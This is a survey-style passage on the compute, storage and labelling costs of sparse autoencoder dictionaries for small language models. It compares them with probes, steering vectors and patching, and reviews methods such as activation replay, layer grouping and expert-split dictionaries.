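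Trained transcoders take little compute to use. An attribution graph needs one backward pass per active latent, so a 20-token prompt with 100 active latents per token needs 2,000 passes, each covering 20 tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, at two FLOPs per parameter per token, this comes to about 2 × 10^14 FLOPs, which an H100 at half its peak speed can do in less than a second. Real runs take longer, because short passes leave much of the chip idle, but still only a tiny fraction of the 210 hours spent on training.

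### What small laboratories pay

Most published studies use far fewer computing resources than these suites because they cover one layer, with a narrow dictionary and less text. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 30 dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in about 17 hours on two A800 graphics processors. The dictionaries covered five designs at six sparsity levels. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens. A set of 30 took 37 hours for Qwen2.5-3B and 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

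By the formula, training the 30 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B took about 7 × 10^18 FLOPs. Gemma Scope took nearly 9,000 times as many. The training time of 17 hours on two A800s suggests that the dictionaries shared their activations. Running the model up to layer 12 separately for each dictionary would have taken 3 to 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, close to the most those GPUs can do in that time at peak speed.

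Reported times for a single dictionary vary widely. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses latents to decide which tokens deserve credit when a model learns from its own answers, needed 8.1 GPU-hours for one dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B and reused it for both mathematics and programming. Extracting the latents and comparing them across answers added 1.1 seconds to training steps of 81 seconds.

At the other end, *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses latents to select training data, reports 116 A100-hours for a dictionary on a Qwen3 model of the same size. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, an expansion factor of 64, and was trained on 80 gigabytes of text.

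The same paper shows that FLOPs alone may be a poor guide to running time. A second dictionary, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 352 A100-hours with the same corpus and expansion factor. Activations in that model have 1,536 numbers instead of 2,048, so each token should have needed only 56% as much compute for the dictionary and slightly less for the model. But training took 44 hours on eight chips, compared with 29 hours on four for the other dictionary, which is three times as many GPU-hours. Some of the difference may come from using the eight chips less efficiently.

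Very small models also save less time than their size suggests. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that fine-tuning an existing dictionary on 20.5 million tokens with one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, took about 22 minutes for Gemma 2 2B and 17 minutes for Pythia-160M. Pythia-160M has a sixteenth as many parameters, so it should have taken a minute or two if compute had been the limit. Fixed overhead, such as loading data and starting each operation, probably took up most of the time.

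A whole research project uses more compute than training its final dictionaries, because researchers also have to try out designs and settings. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce feature splitting and absorption, lists 300 hours on an H800 for all its dictionaries. Peak memory use was 65 GB, more than a consumer card has.

Testing the dictionaries can take longer than training them. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues needed about 54 minutes per dictionary for six tests from SAEBench, or 27 hours for all 30, compared with 17 hours of training. Their steering test took about 15 hours per dictionary because the model had to write answers for 100 latents at several steering strengths. For 30 dictionaries, it would take 450 hours, plus $150 in fees for the language model that judged the answers.

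Chanin also used more compute for testing than for training when he tracked benchmark scores during training. Training one set of dictionaries took about 48 H100-hours, while testing checkpoints from many stages of training took 500 to 650. He estimates that the whole project used two to three times the compute he itemised.

Labels add to the cost when a suite is meant for other people to use. At the earlier estimate of $210 for labelling 16,384 latents and scoring the labels with two cheap tests, labelling 78 dictionaries of that size for Gemma 3 1B would cost about $16,000. Training them takes roughly 43 H100-hours in the ideal case, including the run that produces the activations, so training would cost as much as the labels only if an H100 cost nearly $400 per hour.

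## Cost and accuracy compared with probes, steering vectors and patching

In the ideal case, training one narrow dictionary for a billion-parameter model takes about five H100-hours. Researchers can answer many of the same questions in seconds with several other methods, if they can name a concept or behaviour and supply examples of it. In the largest direct comparisons, these methods have usually given better results too.

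### Five cheaper methods

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations. It multiplies the activation x by a weight vector w, adds an offset b, and turns the sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). If x has n entries, the probe has n + 1 parameters, or 1,153 for Gemma 3 1B. Training it requires texts labelled as having or lacking a property, and nearly all the compute goes into running the model over them. For 2,000 texts of 100 tokens, that is 200,000 tokens × 2 × 10^9 FLOPs per token = 4 × 10^14 FLOPs, which an H100 at half its peak speed can do in less than a second.

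A difference-of-means vector needs two contrasting sets of texts, such as one about baseball and one about other subjects. The researcher averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The dot product of this vector with a new activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations steers the model towards the concept. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues used averages of this kind to find their refusal direction.

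Activation patching finds which components of a model contribute to a behaviour. It needs two prompts with different likely continuations, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on the first prompt with one component's output replaced by its value from the second. If "are" becomes much more likely, that component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Each component takes one run, so testing the 52 attention and MLP sublayers of Gemma 3 1B takes 54 runs, including the two original ones. Testing every neuron in GPT-2 small would take nearly 37,000 runs.

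Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, using the gradient approximation that Marks and colleagues applied to latents. Two forward passes record each component's output on the two prompts, and one backward pass computes how fast the answer changes with each number in those outputs.

The logit lens shows which next tokens an intermediate activation favours. It multiplies the activation by the matrix that the model applies after its last layer to compute the logits. For Gemma 3 1B, this takes 2 × 1,152 × 262,000 ≈ 6 × 10^8 FLOPs. Xiao and Wilson describe a more reliable version, the tuned lens, which first multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, both learned for that layer. The matrix and offset have about 1.3 million parameters per layer in a model of this size.

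The table gives an example of each method on Gemma 3 1B. The patching and logit-lens examples use 20-token prompts. The backward pass doesn't need gradients for the model's weights, so it takes about as much compute as a forward pass.

| Method | What it needs | Example | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 2,000 texts of 100 tokens | 4 × 10^14 |
| Difference of means | Two contrasting sets of texts | 144 texts of 100 tokens | 2.9 × 10^13 |
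| Activation patching | A pair of prompts and one run per component | 52 sublayers | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| Attribution patching | A pair of prompts | All components, in three passes | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| Logit lens | One prompt | Last token, at all 26 layers | 5.6 × 10^10 |
| Dictionary of 16,384 latents | Unlabelled text | One layer, 4 billion tokens | 8.9 × 10^18 |

The dictionary takes about 22,000 times as much compute as the probe. Almost all of the extra compute goes into running the model over 4 billion tokens instead of 200,000.

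### How many questions pay for a dictionary

If the concepts are known and labelled examples exist, reusing a dictionary for many questions never makes up for the compute used to train it. A classifier built on the dictionary's latents needs the same texts and the same model run as an ordinary probe, and the encoder adds about 2% to the compute. The dictionary saves effort only if the researcher can look up a latent with a suitable label instead of using labelled examples.

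How much that saves depends on the price of examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, used GPT-4o mini to write 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent per concept. At that price, examples for 16,384 concepts, one for each latent in a narrow dictionary, would cost about $140, compared with about $210 for labelling the latents and scoring the labels. Running Gemma 3 1B over all those examples would take about 5% of the compute needed for the dictionary, not counting the compute GPT-4o mini uses to write them. Wu and colleagues have built collections with one direction for each of about 16,000 concepts.

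Examples cost more when people have to judge them. At an assumed 10 cents per text, labelling 2,000 texts for a probe costs $200. At an assumed $3 an hour for an H100, training the dictionary costs about $15 and labelling its latents another $210, so the dictionary would pay for itself by the second question if a latent found by its label works as well as a probe. For models with a published suite, someone else has already paid for the training and often for the labels.

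Probes can't be used when the questions are not known in advance, because nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. The dictionary then competes with other ways of finding hypotheses, and Peng and colleagues recommend using dictionaries for this purpose.

### Detecting a named concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries from Gemma Scope. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard kinds trained directly on the activations, including a linear probe. The score was the AUC, the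 probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

With so many tasks and dictionaries, latent-based classifiers would sometimes score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner would, and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the latent-based classifiers added. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, latent-based classifiers had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

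Latents brought no meaningful average gain when the researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. They had expected latents to help under these harder conditions, because a probe on a few meaningful units should overfit less than one on thousands of arbitrary coordinates.

Latents also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", with no language specified. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

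Dictionaries with a higher L0 made better classifiers, while width made little difference. But a higher L0 also leaves more latents to examine on each token, which makes it harder to use one dictionary for both interpretation and classification.

These classifiers used only the last token, which may put latents at a disadvantage if the evidence is spread through the text. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers therefore gave the latent-based classifiers each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Their share of wins over the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines included an attention probe, which also uses the whole text. An attention probe learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them, and outputs the weighted average of the scores.

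The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement with more positive studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions one by Gallifant and colleagues, in which latents from the whole text beat probes that used only the last token. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, baselines matter, but the whole disagreement should not be attributed to them, because the studies also chose latents and trained classifiers differently.

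Newer dictionaries may not close the gap. The same study compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU dictionaries to Matryoshka ones, and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. On SynthSAEBench's artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary. (F1 penalises both false alarms and misses.) Vague concepts or wrong labels can't explain this gap, because each feature in that data is a known direction. However, the probes were trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, far more than most real tasks offer.

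Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results in 2025 from a closer study of one task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, even when the prompt included a jailbreak. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. A linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents could, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half the gap.

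Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new ones. Restricting the classifier to a few latents can't have caused this loss, because the probe could use the entire reconstruction.

The researchers also considered an explanation that would not count against the dictionary: "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model, or even a simple combination of a few. If so, even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it, while a probe could still find a direction that mixes many weak signals. This made them less sure that an ideal dictionary should win this test, but they still took the result as evidence against dictionaries for practical detection.

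The team gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar results, but it did not abandon the method. Two of the post's authors, McDougall and Conmy, went on to lead the work on Gemma Scope 2. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by the group behind the 113-task study, similarly distinguishes between pursuing a more ambitious version of the method and believing that current dictionaries work well.

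### Detection and steering on Gemma 2 2B

AxBench is more relevant to small models because half of its experiments use the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. Methods such as the linear probe and the difference of means learned each concept from 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not. Fine-tuning used only the 72 that contained it, and prompting used none, because a language model wrote the prompt from the concept's description. The detection test included misleading texts that used a word related to the concept in another sense.

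In the steering test, each method pushed the model towards a concept while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the final score zero, whether the answer ignores the concept or repeats it so much that it gets a zero for fluency.

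In the table, detection scores are AUCs and steering scores run from 0 to 2. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

| Method | Detection, layer 10 | Detection, layer 20 | Steering, layer 10 | Steering, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
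| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Latent with the concept as its label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Latent chosen using the examples | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | – | – |

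The labelled latents have low detection scores mostly because of their labels. Ignoring the labels and choosing the latent that best separated the training examples raised detection at layer 10 from 0.735 to 0.924. But this method requires the same examples as a probe, and it did only about as well as a classifier that counts words. The high score for word counts also suggests that these concepts were fairly easy to detect, probably because GPT-4o mini tended to express each one in the same few words.

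Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen using the examples steered slightly worse than the labelled ones, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, was among the worst at steering. A probe's weights can include components that only cancel out unrelated variation. These components help classify text, but adding them to an activation pushes the model in directions unrelated to the concept.

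The difference-of-means vector clearly beat the labelled latents at layer 10 but was only slightly better at layer 20, and both were far behind prompting. Prompting is therefore the practical way to make a small model mention a topic such as baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can be an unfair standard because developers train these models to follow instructions. Developers may also want an alternative because users can get around a prompt with a jailbreak. Neither point explains why the latents did worse than a vector computed by subtracting one average from another.

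Wu and colleagues say better labels might have improved the dictionaries' results, because the published labels mostly describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For Gemma 2 2B, they also had to use dictionaries trained on the original model because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. This mismatch seems less important, because steering scores were similar on Gemma 2 9B, where dictionaries for the instruction-tuned model were available.

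### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Wang and colleagues tested whether dictionaries that are easier to label also steer better, as they should if labels were the main problem. They compared label scores from SAEBench with steering scores from AxBench for 90 dictionaries, 30 for each of three models. The dictionary with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. The overall Kendall's τ (the share of pairs where the rankings agree minus the share where they disagree) was 0.298.

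The association was weaker for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.22, which could be due to chance, and stronger for Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.46. It was also stronger for sparser dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 among those with an L0 of about 50 and a τ close to zero or slightly negative among those with an L0 above 500. A good average label score is therefore some reason to expect better steering from a sparse dictionary, but not from a dense one.

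Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well, regardless of their labels. They amplified the latents one at a time and measured how much each changed the average log probability of the model's most likely next tokens. They treated latents that caused a large increase or decrease as candidates. This method takes one run per latent, plus one with no latent amplified. Testing all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 3 1B dictionary on a 20-token prompt takes about 6.6 × 10^14 FLOPs, not much more than the probe in the earlier example.

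| Latents used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the test | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score is an earlier selection method. Wang and colleagues say their method improves on it by 52.52% on average, but the scores in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. They may have averaged the percentage gains of individual dictionaries, which gives more weight to dictionaries with low starting scores.

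The study also claims that interpretability stops mattering for the latents that steer best. Its evidence is a τ of −0.07 between a dictionary's label score and its percentage gain from selection. A dictionary that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this correlation doesn't show whether well-labelled latents steer better among those selected. Comparing label scores with steering scores after selection would be a more direct test.

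### Choosing latents for steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines the output score, along with an input score, to distinguish two roles a latent can play. Both scores use the logit lens to find the tokens that a latent's direction promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent is amplified. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This fits the AxBench results, where the published labels came from text that activates the latents.

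Selection raises the average partly by leaving out difficult concepts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each latent had its own concept, so dropping a latent also dropped its concept from the test. That is fine for testing whether a dictionary contains any latents that steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't replace it with one that has a better latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published labels with tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Using two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, they predicted each post's tags from the share of its tokens on which each latent was active. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag in each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. On several forums, the latents steered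 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still less well than prompting.

The concepts were different from those in AxBench and probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier concepts can't fully explain the higher steering scores. When they measured only whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between steering and prompting almost disappeared for latents matched to human tags, but remained for latents with the published labels. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the matching. This is good evidence that a well-chosen label can predict what a latent does to the output.

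It is weaker evidence that dictionaries can replace supervised methods. The procedure needs labelled posts, and keeping only the best 50 pairs again leaves out the concepts for which no latent works. The procedure can also take up to a day on an H100 machine for each forum, longer than it would ideally take to train a narrow dictionary for a small model. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with latents in finished products, calling it "an exercise in controlled damage". They think steering is mainly useful for checking whether labels are right.

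Other selection methods also start from examples of the concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes one that scores each latent by the difference between its average values on two contrasting datasets, divided by the sum of its variances on them. A small but consistent difference can therefore score higher than a large but erratic one. For example, a latent with averages of 3 and 1 and a variance of 0.5 on each dataset scores 2 / 1 = 2, while one with averages of 5 and 1 and a variance of 4 on each scores 4 / 8 = 0.5.

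Another method in the same paper takes the difference between the average latent values on the two datasets, keeps the largest positive and negative entries, and decodes them into a steering vector. If the dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly and the researcher kept all the entries, the result would be the ordinary difference-of-means vector, because the decoder is linear and its offset cancels out. The dictionary therefore filters a vector that the researcher could have calculated without it. This may remove unrelated differences between the datasets, but it can also remove part of the concept.

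*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second problem. Across several tasks and steering methods, it found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice. Latents whose directions were similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, including some that the ranking would leave out. Feature splitting could cause this by spreading one concept over several latents. The paper suggests including these latents, but finding them requires training the probe first.

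Even a relevant latent may be hard to use in late layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) screened latents by how much more often they were active on task prompts than on neutral ones, discarded those that barely changed the output, and tested the rest at strengths of up to 20. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the measurements fell outside this range at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36.

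### Where no labels exist

Researchers looking for mistakes in a dataset often have labels, but not for the mistakes themselves. While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues checked which of the dictionary's latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts. One of the best responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well using punctuation alone. The team corrected this and similar differences before training the linear probe. The probe then outperformed the dictionary, with a nearly perfect score on new prompts, but the dictionary may have contributed to that score by helping to expose flaws in the data.

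Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But they could also find the problem without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. On a model with a billion parameters, that would take 5.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, about 1/1,600 of the compute needed to train a dictionary.

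When a dataset has several flaws, a probe's strongest responses may reveal only the most obvious one or a mixture of several, because the probe has a single direction. A dictionary gives the researcher a separate latent to inspect for each flaw it has learned.

Latents can also be less affected by wrong labels, because the dictionary is trained without labels. In CoLA, a set of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it differed from the official labels were in fact ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On sentences whose labels appeared to be wrong, the single latent did much better than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

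That comparison favours the latent, because a classifier that has learned the original labels well will be wrong on exactly those sentences. When the researchers tested both on all the sentences, using the corrected labels, they were about equally accurate. The logistic regression's disagreements with the original labels also pointed to mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem again did not require the dictionary.

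The same division between prediction and discovery appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with other methods on a model of particle-detector data. A linear probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.925, the size of the model's error in estimating a particle's direction, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for that property. But without any labels, the autoencoder separated clean from auxiliary detector activity, which PCA had combined into one direction.

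A researcher checking a dataset can use a dictionary from a different model than the one they plan to train. Smith and colleagues point out that the flaws are in the data, so any model with a good set of dictionaries can help reveal them. A team preparing data for a large model could run the data through Gemma 2 2B and a published dictionary instead of training its own.

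## Methods that lower the cost

The most useful method depends on which part of the work uses the most resources. For one narrow dictionary on Gemma 3 1B, running the language model takes most of the compute, so a more efficient way to train the dictionary would hardly help. For a suite of wide dictionaries, training them takes almost all the compute. In both cases, a small laboratory may run out of disk space before compute.

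### Replaying a smaller set of activations

A dictionary is normally trained on each activation once, so training on 4 billion tokens requires 4 billion activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how many of them can be repeats. They stored U activations and trained on N in total, making N/U passes over the stored set.

A set of activations that is too small will miss some features, and repeating the same set doesn't add them. Suppose a feature is present on one token in a million. If tokens were independent, a set of 1 million activations would miss the feature 37% of the time, and a set of 20 million almost never would. Tokens from the same document are related, so a real set has to be larger to give the same coverage.

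The main experiment used BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 32 on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 of them, with four widths, three training lengths and eight set sizes. They counted a set as sufficient if explained variance came within 0.005 of the best result for that width and training length. These are the results for 1.28 billion training tokens:

| Latents | Best explained variance | Sufficient set | Storage saving |
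|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 32–64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 16–32 times |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 8–16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 4–8 times |

The lower end of each range is the smallest set that met the standard, and the upper end is the next size Koriagin and colleagues tested, so the true minimum may be somewhat below the range. They use the lower ends to report savings of 8 to 64 times across all their experiments. For the narrowest dictionary, storage falls from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. The sufficient set doubles when the dictionary's width doubles, but it hardly grows with training length once the dictionary is well trained, so longer training increases the saving.

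To describe how repeats lose their value, they calculate an effective number of activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, N/U − 1, and R* is a fitted number that sets how quickly repeats stop helping. While R is much smaller than R*, N_eff is close to N, so a repeat is almost as useful as a new activation. As R grows far beyond R*, N_eff levels off at U(1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing.

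R* falls by about 31% each time the dictionary width doubles. The fitted R* is about 24 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and about 8 for one with 128,000. For the narrower dictionary, 64 passes over 20 million activations are therefore equivalent to one pass over about 465 million new ones, but for the wider dictionary they are equivalent to only about 180 million.

It may seem odd that 465 million effective activations do nearly as well as 1.28 billion. The reason is that the gain from more data shrinks quickly:

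explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

Here D is the width in thousands and N_eff is in millions, the units that reproduce the published results. The last term is 0.015 for 1.28 billion new activations and 0.024 for the 465 million effective ones, a difference of 0.009. The measured difference was under 0.005. In half of the 12 combinations of width and training length, the formula overestimated the set size needed by one step.

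Replay doesn't change the compute needed to train the dictionary, which still processes N activations. But the language model has to run over only U tokens if the researcher stores the activations. If the Llama figures carry over to Gemma 3 1B, 40 million activations would be enough for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. They would fill 92 gigabytes instead of 9.2 terabytes, and producing them would take three minutes of H100 time instead of 4.4 hours. Total H100 time for one dictionary would fall from 4.9 hours to less than 0.6. For 78 such dictionaries, storage would still fall a hundredfold, but compute would fall by only about 10%. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

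The same pattern appeared at two other layers, with TopK and JumpReLU, and on three sizes of Qwen3. But the size of the sufficient set depends on the text and on the permitted loss in explained variance. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, the set was 40 million activations for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text. Halving the permitted loss doubled the set for three of the four widths.

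Label scores stayed high with the smaller sets, and accuracy at classifying texts hardly changed. Absorption rose with set size for two of the three widths tested, in line with the earlier results on Qwen3-8B, so a smaller set may reduce it. These tests don't show whether replay yields the same latents as new data would. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also found that dictionaries with similar reconstruction scores can share few latents. A set of 20 million activations will usually miss a feature that appears on one token in 100 million, and missing it has almost no effect on explained variance. Replay is therefore safer for studying common features than for finding rare ones.

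### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to train one dictionary for several layers.

They first measure the average angular distance between the activations of every pair of layers, using 10 million tokens. Starting with each layer in its own group, they repeatedly merge the two groups whose combination has the smallest distance between its two most different layers. They then take the largest distance within each group and average these over the groups. They choose the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2, because reconstruction got worse more quickly above that value.

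Each group's dictionary trains on as many activations as an ordinary one, 1 billion here, but each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. The last layer has its own dictionary because its activations behave differently. The table gives the compute saved on three Pythia models and the percentage by which the model's loss rises when reconstructions replace the activations. The designs in the last three columns use equal compute.

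| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Loss rise, grouped by angle | Loss rise, equal groups | Loss rise, small dictionary per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

Compared with full-sized dictionaries for every layer, grouping raised the loss by a further 0.6 percentage points and left another 1.5% of the variance unexplained. This is a moderate drop in quality for half the compute, and a smaller one than making every dictionary narrower would cause. How the layers are grouped matters less. Simply dividing them into groups of nearly equal size did almost as well, and on Pythia-160M it did less damage to the model's predictions.

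Sharing dictionaries also reduces the number of latents to label, which may save more than the reduction in training, since labels cost more than training. Ghilardi and colleagues tested 64 random latents per dictionary and found that labels for grouped dictionaries scored about as well as those for ordinary ones.

These results cover only the residual stream. The output of an attention or MLP sublayer is a single contribution to the stream, and there is less reason to expect it to resemble the next layer's contribution. Grouping suits transcoders even less, because two MLP sublayers can produce different outputs from the same input, and one transcoder can't reproduce both. Grouping is therefore little help for tracing circuits.

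### Skipping the calculations for inactive latents

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists six main calculations in a training step. Five of them involve only the active latents, because an inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level programs that fetch only the decoder columns of the active latents. With 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, decoding one token takes 38 million FLOPs when multiplying the whole matrix, but only 49,000 when adding the columns of 32 active latents.

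This saving doesn't change the reconstruction, so it doesn't reduce quality. For an ordinary dictionary, the saving is at most sixfold, because the program must still compute every pre-activation to find out which latents are active.

Sparse kernels save more compute in a cross-layer transcoder, where most of the parameters are in the decoders. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B CLT, a dense program would use about 26 billion FLOPs per training token, while computing the pre-activations alone takes 0.6 billion, so sparse kernels could reduce compute by a factor of about 40 at most. Real savings are smaller because fetching scattered columns is slower than multiplying whole matrices. McDougall and colleagues used a version of these kernels for their multi-layer dictionaries and report that compute then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, not its square. All the decoder parameters still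 have to be in memory.

Mudide and colleagues reduce the remaining calculation by splitting the dictionary into smaller ones, called experts. A small network, the router, assigns each expert a probability and sends the activation to the most probable one, so only that expert computes its pre-activations. Multiplying the expert's output by its probability gives the router a gradient during training, and an additional loss penalizes uneven use of the experts.

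Training a dictionary of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small normally takes 226 million FLOPs per token. Splitting the dictionary into 16 experts of 1,536 latents each reduces this to about 14 million, including the router. Researchers can keep the saving or use it to train more latents.

With equal compute, the split dictionaries reconstructed activations better than ordinary TopK ones, and they often reached the same error with about a tenth of the compute. With equal width, they did worse. These are the results for eight experts and an L0 of 64, with the same total number of latents in both designs:

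| Activations | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, split | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

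The loss in quality is small on the residual stream but substantial for the outputs of both sublayers. One cause is that when activations containing the same feature go to two experts, both have to learn it. In the split dictionaries, between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-copy (cosine similarity above 0.9), while the ordinary dictionaries had none.

Mudide and colleagues found the latents about as easy to label as ordinary ones. They did not test steering or circuits. Duplicate latents might complicate both, because setting one latent to zero would leave its copies in place. They measured FLOPs rather than running times, and they expect the method to work best on large clusters, with each expert on its own chip. Someone training one narrow dictionary on Gemma 3 1B could save at most half an hour on an H100.

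### Starting from a trained dictionary

A dictionary that starts close to its final state needs less training. This is easiest to arrange for the instruction-tuned version of a model that already has dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues collected users' prompts from two public datasets, had the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models answer them, and continued training the original dictionaries on the resulting activations. They say this speeds up training and preserves reconstruction quality. Most latents also keep their identity, so researchers can compare a latent before and after instruction tuning.

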